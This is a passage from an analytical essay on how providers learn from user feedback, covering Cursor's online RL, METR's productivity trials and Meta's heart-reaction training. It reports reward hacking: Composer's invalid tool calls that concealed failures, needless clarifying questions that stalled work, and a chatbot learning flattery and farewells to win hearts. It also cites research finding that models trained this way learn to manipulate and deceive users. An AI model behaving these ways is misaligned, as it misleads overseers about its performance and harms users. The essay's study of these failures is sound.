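Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest and that automatic grading hides its value. They first had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of a good answer to each of 500 hard questions, so they knew what was wrong with each of the 2,000 faulty answers. Gemini reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a condition. For example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a short remark about each error, as if from a user who had noticed it.

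Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without the remark. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with it and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed about four fifths with it and just under half without it. Vaguer remarks helped less. Being told only that the answer was wrong raised Gemini's rate by 3.4 percentage points instead of 9.3. The team repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

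A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged pairs of revisions without seeing the remark. In some pairs, only the revision made with the remark had fixed the problem, so the judge should have preferred that revision every time. Among such pairs from Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred it in 54.6% of the artificial cases and 34% of the real ones.

The judge could recognise these errors when it compared each original answer with its damaged copy, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. But a full revision also changes the tone, order and formatting, and the judge seems to have favoured polish over the repair. A user who is about to run the database command has a reason to check the command itself, and knows which accounts it should keep.

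The artificial cases show how much an accurate remark can help, but not how often users make accurate remarks, because a model wrote all the remarks. In the real cases, the model used to decide whether each revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the artificial cases). This check also favours revisions made with the complaint, because it tests whether a revision did what the complaint requested, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable choices.

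The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model fix the answer the user complained about. Liu and colleagues asked whether training on complaints improves answers to other people's questions. The same complaint could easily do one without the other.

The two studies disagree about why revisions that use feedback lose in direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers using a reward model, which predicts how well an answer will be received. Answers written with the user's complaint beat those written without it only 48% of the time in LMSYS and 44% in WildChat, even when the reward model was given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar pattern and attribute it to bias in the judge, which is plausible for these comparisons. Bias is a less convincing explanation for the training results,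 because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions and still found gains on one and losses on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training too, but they did not train a model.

### Three readings of "make it shorter"

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave "Make it shorter" as an example of personal feedback to set aside, but like the request for a vegan recipe, it may matter for judging whether a model suits the user. Terse follow-ups like this are also common. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), earlier research found that they and short retries make up most of the usable feedback in chat logs.

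Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for an email to tell her tenants that the water will be off on Thursday morning. It writes 180 words. She replies "make it shorter", gets a 60-word version and leaves. The padding may have irritated her, or she may have decided after reading the draft to pin it up in the lift as well. Perhaps she always starts with a full draft and cuts it down.

The wording of a user's next message is not enough to show whether the previous answer dissatisfied them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, and both marked the result as unsatisfactory and replied only "SHORTER". Another user, who asked for "5 more" unusual uses for a brick, had also marked the previous answer. But a Japanese user who replied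 "No, that's the one currently airing" had not, although this is the clearest correction of the three.

The researchers trained and prompted models to identify messages that followed a dissatisfying answer. The score is roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow such an answer, averaged over strict and lenient settings. In 107 English conversations, the best score from the message alone was 33%, compared with 18% for guessing. Adding the same user's previous message raised one method's score from 20% to 33%, which suggests that a change in how someone writes can help identify a dissatisfying answer. The smaller Polish, Spanish and Japanese samples showed no consistent gain.

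We could learn more about Ruth from a longer history. Her log might, for example, contain 12 earlier emails of the same kind, six with first drafts of more than 150 words and six with first drafts of fewer than 80.

| Drafts after which Ruth asked for cuts | Likely meaning of "make it shorter" | What it says about the models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 long, 0 of 6 short | A complaint about length | The one that writes shorter drafts suits her better |
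| 5 of 6 long, 5 of 6 short | Her normal second step | Very little |
| 0 of 6 long, 0 of 6 short | A new wish for this email | Little, unless one model would have asked where the text was going |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the top row. If length made no difference to Ruth, the probability that all five requests would follow long drafts is 6/792, less than 1%. A dozen conversations can therefore reveal a strong and specific habit, even though an average Google developer's eight complaints were not enough to rank two models. An earlier email conversation that Ruth began with "keep it under 80 words" would also support the complaint reading, especially if the assistant could see it.

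Even a real complaint about length may not show which model serves her better. She had to send one extra message because of the length, but a concise model that got the day wrong would be worse for her.

The public collections rarely allow this kind of check, but Ruth's provider may well have the conversations it needs.

### What the mouse and eyes add

Unlike Ruth, some users never write a second message. For these users, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for evidence in how people read. They recruited 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker picked a topic from Wikipedia and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 of the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the mouse's position and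 used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

Programs that saw only the question and the two answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding features from mouse and eye tracking, such as how long and how far someone had read, raised accuracy to 64%. The mouse features helped more than the eye features, especially for long answers, which people had to scroll. The 64% is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

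It is unclear whether these signals would predict a new person's choices. The researchers divided the comparisons into training and test sets but do not say that they kept each person's comparisons in the same set, and 27 of the 59 workers had completed 80% of the tasks. The program was therefore probably trained on other choices by most of the people whose choices it predicted. A proper test would train it on 58 workers and predict the choices of the 59th.

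There are reasons to doubt that it would do as well. Some workers read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read at all. If someone finishes everything, reaching the last line doesn't show which answers they prefer. The researchers' predictions explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5 that workers gave single answers, partly because some people score more generously than others. But identifying each of the five busiest workers to the program did not improve its predictions. The signals may work similarly for different people, though the dataset is small enough to miss a real difference.

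Even if the signals did carry over, a provider would need many of them. Suppose a user prefers model A's answer 70% of the time and the program identifies the preferred answer with 64% accuracy. The program will pick A in about 56% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36), and a lead that small would take roughly 300 comparisons to exceed the usual margin of error. A provider could improve the accuracy by calibrating the program to the user, but would first have to ask that user which answers they preferred.

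## Coding tools: kept edits, felt speed and measured speed

A code editor can record what its user does with each suggestion, without a webcam or a follow-up message. Cursor, an editor with AI built in, offers completions while a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept one. The feature, also called Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. The number of suggestions a busy programmer accepts or rejects in a morning could easily exceed the number of complaints the average Google developer made in nine weeks.

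### Accepting a suggestion

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the feature on these reactions. In their simplified version, the model gains 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and scores 0 when it shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

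0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model trained to maximize this score will therefore show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. Training requires users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

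The 25% threshold assumes that a rejected suggestion sets the user back a third as much as an accepted one helps them. If a rejection sets them back by c and an acceptance helps them by g, the threshold should be c / (c + g). For a programmer who loses their train of thought at every wrong suggestion, c may equal g, which would make the right threshold 50%. It should be close to zero for someone who barely notices wrong suggestions. The same model could suit one of them and irritate the other, and a log of accepted suggestions doesn't record c.

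After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if a user had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept 38% of 79, which is still about 30, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. If the accepted suggestions were as useful as before, users got about the same help with fewer interruptions.

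The acceptance rate alone would not have shown this, because a provider can raise it by withholding suggestions. If 60 of the 100 suggestions each have a 40% chance of acceptance and the other 40 each have a 15% chance, the user accepts, on average, 24 of the first group and 6 of the second. A filter that hides the second group raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 40% without improving any suggestion, and the user loses six completions they wanted. As with Ana's thumbs-down, counts are more informative than shares, so an analyst comparing two models for one programmer would need the number of accepted and rejected suggestions per hour of similar work.

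### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is the model that Cursor uses as a coding agent for larger jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains it on live use. The editor first records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor's systems convert the responses into rewards, which are numbers that score each action. A cycle draws on billions of tokens (word fragments that language models read and write). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the updated model, including on its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything. If it passes, Cursor releases it, and the next cycle begins with users' responses to the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours.

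Cursor used A/B tests to compare versions of Composer 1.5 and reported three changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three improved. The post omits starting values, sample sizes, margins of error and how long an edit must survive to count as kept. Kept edits also have the same weakness as Tab's acceptance rate. If the measure is a share of the edits made, a model that attempts only safe edits will score well, so a reader would also want to know whether the new version made as many edits as the old one.

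Changes of this size are almost impossible to detect in a single developer's log. If the old version's edits survived 80% of the time and the 2.28% is a relative increase, the new version's edits survive 81.8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an analyst would need about 7,300 of the developer's edits with each version, even if every edit were independent of the others, and Cursor would have replaced both versions many times before the developer made that many.

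### Two faults in the reward

Training a model on a measured score can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases, both resulting from flaws in how Cursor counted.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls, presumably as bad data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Suppose it fails 60 of 100 hard tasks and makes an invalid call in 40 of those failures. Discarding those 40 leaves 60 tasks, 20 of them failures, so the recorded failure rate is 33% while users experience 60%. This is selection bias again, but here the model being evaluated influenced which cases were discarded. Cursor fixed the problem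 by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Sometimes the user wants a question, as when a request for pagination could mean two different designs. But under this reward a question never scored lower than a risky edit, so the share of responses with edits kept falling until Cursor noticed and changed the formula.

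Tab's simplified reward has the same structure, with a score of 0 for doing nothing. This causes little trouble there because a programmer who sees no completion keeps typing. But a needless question about a task the programmer has handed over forces them to stop, read it and reply, and a score of 0 leaves out that interruption. People also differ in how much they mind the extra effort, and someone who likes to settle the design first may welcome a question that a colleague would call stalling.

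### Whether real users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that the cheating is more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a successful cheat simply produces a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report.

This argument has some merit, since a simulated user does not come back an hour later to say that the tests still fail. But neither of Cursor's examples shows a user's complaint exposing a hack. The company found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Cursor doesn't say in the post how it found the broken tool calls, and users' reactions to them could not have corrected the reward, because Cursor was throwing those cases away. Users' experience can serve as a check on the model only if the provider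 records it and counts it correctly.

The argument also depends on Jackson and colleagues' own condition, "If our reward truly captures what users want". Users can react only to what they notice, and the reward includes only what they do soon afterwards. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it wrote code that looked fine at a glance but failed at the end of the month, the edit would count as kept and the developer would have no reason to complain in time. Such cases could be common, since few failures drew a visible objection in Potts and Sudhof's study. The argument is most convincing for hacks that leave a task visibly unfinished, but it fails for hacks that please the user, which is the danger in Meta's use of heart reactions.

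Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since the user will judge finished work. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. These would fit some users' needs better, though the reward would still come from a group of users.

### What an edit shows about one person

An edit is more informative than an acceptance because it contains the text the user wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a provider can learn from an edit. If an assistant drafts an email and the user changes it before sending, the edited version can serve as an example for the model to copy. The two versions can also serve as a preference, with the edited one ranked above the draft. Finally, the amount of change can serve as a penalty, which is zero if the user sends the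 draft untouched. The model learns the preferences shared by the people whose edits it is trained on, or one person's preferences if all the edits are theirs.

These readings differ when a user corrects only part of what they dislike. Someone might want emails that are brief, respectful and without emojis, but on a busy day only delete the emojis. A model that copies the edited email will learn to write long emails without emojis, while a model trained on the preference learns only that the edited version was better, which is still true. The paper assumes that edits tend to move a text towards an ideal one, and that from any draft the user has at least some chance γ of writing the ideal text. One round of editing then shrinks the gap between the model's texts and the ideal to at most 1 − γ of its former size, so a model that copies the edits will have little gap left if γ is close to 1 but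 may keep most of it if γ is small.

The researchers tested this by having a language model play the user and edit emails or summaries according to a hidden list of preferences, which depended on the kind of article. A thorough editor applied the whole list every time, and a partial editor applied a random part of it. The researchers trained a small model on 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries, then had it write 200 new texts for a thorough editor. The table shows how much editing those texts needed relative to their length, so lower is better.

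| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor in the log | Summaries, partial editor in the log | Emails, thorough editor in the log | Emails, partial editor in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

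Copying a partial editor's summaries was almost useless, as the theory predicts. No method was best in every column. The last row is the most relevant to per-user fit because the system chose between models for the user it was serving. It tracked the average amount of editing each model had needed and picked the model with the lowest average, after subtracting an allowance that shrank as it tried that model more often. The system therefore explored early and then settled. This method's largest shortfall against the best method in any column was 0.16, about the same as for "both at once" and far smaller than for the others.

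In practice, a model often serves someone other than the user in the log. The researchers tested this by having a different language model do the editing in the test, and got much the same ranking. But the new editor had the same hidden preferences, so the test resembles moving a model from one employee to another in a company with a strict house style. It does not show what happens to a person who wants long, warm emails when the log came from people who cut them down. Switching between models would not help that person either if every model had learned from the same log.

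All these users were programs, and the researchers leave a study with people to future work. The amounts of data are also unrealistic for one person, who would need almost three years to edit 10,000 emails at ten a day. And the number of changed words is a crude measure of what went wrong. Ruth changes only one word when she corrects "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in the assistant's email telling her tenants when the water will be off, but twenty when she rewrites the greeting and sign-off because she enjoys it.

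### When almost everything is kept

Whether people keep a model's edits is a useful signal only if they sometimes discard them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A developer there proposes a change in a pull request, and someone then merges it into the project. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a coding benchmark. These people therefore used both a stronger and a weaker model, and the timing of the switch had nothing to do with their tasks.

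Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 changed the share of pull requests merged within a week by +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). In a second analysis, merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) among developers who upgraded to newer models.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests, because developers merged nearly all the pull requests anyway. In a sample of 2,019, 95% of merges were by the person who wrote the pull request, and in 90% of cases nobody else had approved it. Among developers about to upgrade, 83.8% had merged every pull request they opened the week before, so no model could have raised their merge rate. Merge rates also don't show whether a model helped a developer finish a change faster or with less irritation, because the developer merges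 it either way.

Where colleagues do review the code, keeping it may create extra work for them. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed work records from 718 firms. AI agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A log of the edits a programmer kept would include the programmer's gain but not the reviewer's extra hours.

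### The 2025 trial: slower work that felt faster

None of these signals measures how long the work would have taken without the tool. Measuring that requires timing comparable tasks done with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. The tools tested are long out of date, but the trial remains valuable because it measured both the time people took and the time they thought they had saved.

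The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use AI. They recorded their own working time, and most also recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour.

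Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The 19% slowdown comes from a regression that adjusts for difficulty, using each developer's prediction of how long the task would take without AI. The plain ratio of average times showed tasks taking 34% longer with AI, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers recorded their own times, which could be wrong, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed a 25% slowdown and the developers' figures showed 24%. So developers who timed each task accurately still came away with the wrong impression of the total.

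The developers had some idea of where AI would help more, though they overestimated how much it helped overall. On the tasks where they had predicted the largest time savings, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. A provider could reasonably use such opinions to sort one user's tasks by how much AI is likely to help, but not to decide whether the user gains at all.

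Cursor's own logs would have given little sign that the tool slowed developers down. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, which might have raised doubts, but 69% of them kept using Cursor after the study. They may have been trading speed for ease. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference. If a developer would, on reflection, prefer slower but less tiring work, the tool may benefit them. But most of these developers thought they had saved time, so they didn't know they were making that trade.

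The paper also estimates the effect for each developer and reports that AI slowed down 75% of them. The data can't show that AI suited the other quarter, because the developers averaged only about 15 tasks each. Based on the variation in task times implied by the width of the overall interval, a developer with eight tasks with AI and seven without would have a confidence interval running from roughly 36% faster to 120% slower. With that much noise, about 71% of developers would appear slowed down even if AI truly slowed every one of them by 19%, which is close to the 75% that Becker and colleagues found.

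### How enthusiasm undermined the follow-up

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, and its result was in the opposite direction from the first trial's.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
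| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than estimated. An increasing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One, who said "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

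Random assignment can't correct for which tasks developers choose to submit, because they choose before the coin flip. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time needed by 5% on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 27%. If the developer submits only the first six, a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after being assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

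Other changes make the two trials hard to compare. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who would have worked without AI for more money. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task took. METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

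Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they strongly approve of it, but not that it saves them time. Developers in the early 2025 trial mistakenly believed that it did. Reluctance also kept some developers out of the second trial, so their speed wasn't measured. They may have been the ones who gained the most from AI, the ones who most enjoyed working with agents, or both.

### Speed and value

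Asking people directly costs less, and their answers are more favorable to AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days, but that was never important enough to spend days on. Value is closer to benefit than speed is, but it is harder to judge from memory. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though METR can't tell whether their estimates were more accurate or they had overcorrected.

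Because developers are reluctant to work without AI, a study can compare two models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Merge rates like Hua's could miss such a gain entirely, because a change that takes half as long still counts as one merge.

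Giving everyone the same task removes the temptation to hold back interesting tasks, but it also removes most of the differences between users' work. Each participant used only one of the models, and anyone who repeated the task with the other would already know which tricks worked. Finding out which model suits a particular researcher would still require randomly assigning the models across that researcher's own tasks.

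## Meta's heart reactions: a rare signal turned into a target

Cursor rewards its models partly for work that users keep. Meta tried a more direct sign of approval, the heart reaction that users can give to an answer from its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict hearts and then trained the chatbot to earn more of them.

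To leave a heart, a user presses and holds an answer and then selects the heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Users give hearts deliberately, so hearts are ratings in the same sense as a thumbs-up, although the paper calls them an implicit signal. Their meaning is less clear, because many come at the end of a conversation, where they may be a polite way of saying goodbye.

### Why Meta chose hearts

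The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They judged long-term satisfaction by retention, or whether a new user was active again 8 to 14 days after their first day. They then used logistic regression to relate retention to the ratings each user gave on the first day, adjusting for the number of prompts and image requests the user had sent and other factors.

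The results are odds ratios for returning, given a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of each rating: 1.08 for hearts, 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 30% of new users normally return, the odds of returning are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.46, so 31.6% return. The paper gives no margins of error, so the gap between 1.08 and 1.05 doesn't establish that hearts are a better signal than thumbs-up.

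This correlation doesn't show that the answers with hearts made people return. A friendly person with free time may give hearts and come back the next week whatever the chatbot writes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of specialists from 15 online platforms, who broadly agreed that such confounding should be expected. Adjusting for a user's activity removes only some of it. The paper cites a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which observational methods with rich controls often gave poor estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

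Even if the whole correlation were causal, it would be too weak to matter here. The largest rise in hearts that Meta achieved, 28%, takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of answers. If the regression counted hearts per answer, that rise of 0.028 percentage points is a tiny fraction of the 10 points behind the odds ratio, and it would bring back about one extra user in 22,000.

Returning to a chatbot is also only a form of approval. Someone may come back every night because they enjoy talking to it and still think, on reflection, that their evenings would be better spent doing something else.

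Retention is more useful when a provider measures it in a randomized test. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues did this on Chai, a social chatbot platform, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They trained a model on users' interactions and used it to reject weak replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for their test, so we don't know whether retention rose along with the number of hearts.

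A short test of retention could still mislead. Facebook once stopped demoting clickbait and similar material in some users' feeds. According to Sigerson and colleagues, those users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. The specialists think such reversals are generally rare but more common when a change affects the quality of content.

### A model that predicts hearts

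To predict hearts, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label for whether the answer got a heart. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 examples would have had hearts, too few to learn much from, so the researchers raised the share to 10%. Collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages.

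This makes the model's scores too high to read as real frequencies. The ordinary chatbot's answers scored 0.022 on average, which would mean that 2.2% of them get a heart, about 22 times the true rate. The scores are still useful for comparing answers.

The researchers first tested the model on 5,000 later conversations. Its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that given one random answer with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two answers usually come from different conversations, so the model can do well without judging the answers at all. For example, if a user has just written "thank you, good night", a heart is more likely whatever the chatbot replies.

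The researchers knew that unmatched examples might cause trouble, so they ran an experiment on a public dataset of annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a model on these answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than a model trained on the full pairs. However, each prompt was equally likely to get either label, so the experiment lacked the strong link between prompt and label that exists with hearts.

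A second test addresses this problem better. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, and scored their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Because the prompts were the same, any differences in average score had to come from the answers. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on live users. Ten versions is a small sample, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.8.

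The model is therefore good at predicting which version will get more hearts, but it cannot predict which will help people more. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. They recommend using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Training the chatbot to earn hearts

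The researchers then trained the chatbot for three goals, which were hearts, helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers, a reward model scored them, and training moved the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one. Separate reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety on their own sets of prompts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned live users to one of the three versions.

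| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose as the reward model had predicted, and helpfulness scores fell. The paper puts the falls at 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score would change nothing about which answers the model prefers, yet it would shrink the larger fall to 10%. Only differences between scores matter. If d is the difference between two answers' scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one is

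1 / (1 + e^(−d))

For a typical pair of answers, annotators would therefore be expected to prefer the baseline slightly more often than the moderate version (about 52% of the time) and noticeably more often than the aggressive version (about 56%).

Most of the visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. In the worst cases, the aggressive version said "bye" in every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. The researchers saw no such repetition in the moderate version, and they listed it in their summary as free of visible reward hacking. But in one of their examples of how it differed from the baseline, it answers a greeting with a reply that begins "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wishes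 the user a wonderful day.

The chatbot learned this from its users. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Cursor's reward hacks exploited faults in how the company counted, but Meta's count was correct and users did give more hearts, so the heart rate couldn't reveal the problem. Someone whose question is only half answered may well give a friendly goodbye a heart, and will then look satisfied in the log.

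However, farewells account for little of the overall gain. In the aggressive version, "bye" appeared in an extra 2.1% of answers. If each of those answers was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the heart rate by about 2%, compared with the total increase of 28%. The warmer tone probably accounts for more of the increase.

Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the test measured hearts per prompt. Suppose conversations average ten messages and one in a hundred conversations ends with a heart, for a heart rate of 0.1%. If the average falls to 7.8 messages, the rate rises by 28% with the same number of hearts. The paper doesn't report messages per conversation or hearts per user, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from shorter conversations.

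### What Meta did with hearts afterwards

A later team at Meta decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models they developed for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built reward models for hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They kept only the thumbs-up and continuation models, and used them to help select training examples.

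They give several reasons, which fit the earlier results closely. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They often skip it after a clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers to questions. The share of positive ratings also differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can score well by recognizing the use. (OpenAI, too, used thumbs ratings in training, for the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.)

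A reward model had also misled the team. In a comparison on users' conversations, it scored version 12 of the chatbot higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. But in a seven-day test with live users, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

This safeguard helps to protect engagement, which was the goal. It would not protect the user's benefit if engagement rose without helping the user. The "bye" habit probably reduces engagement, so an engagement test might catch it, but the same test would favour a chatbot that keeps people talking after they have what they came for.

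### Whose approval moved the average

Han and colleagues used a language model to sort the live conversations by purpose. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Hearts were already common in emotional conversations, so the training data came disproportionately from people who use the chatbot this way.

The new version may be better for some users. A person who wants comfort after an argument may benefit from a warmer reply, and the rate of heart reactions can reflect that. But the same training also changed the chatbot for someone who asks it about spreadsheet formulas and never gives hearts. That person may get less helpful answers and fewer useful questions, but the rate won't show it because they gave no hearts to begin with.

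The test also counted prompts rather than people, so someone who sent 200 messages influenced the average 200 times as much as someone who sent one. The paper doesn't report how many people gave the hearts. The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* reports a study of 52 million Facebook users in which the most active 3% produced 52% of likes, shares, reactions and comments. Chatbot users may behave differently, but if hearts were similarly concentrated, a small minority largely determined what the reward model learned.

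Training on feedback from a minority can do worse than make a model too cheerful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained models on simulated users' ratings and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and Han and colleagues found nothing of this kind. The result still matters for judging whether a model serves a particular user, because an average over all users could easily hide harm to 2% of them.

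### Why a million prompts are not a million users

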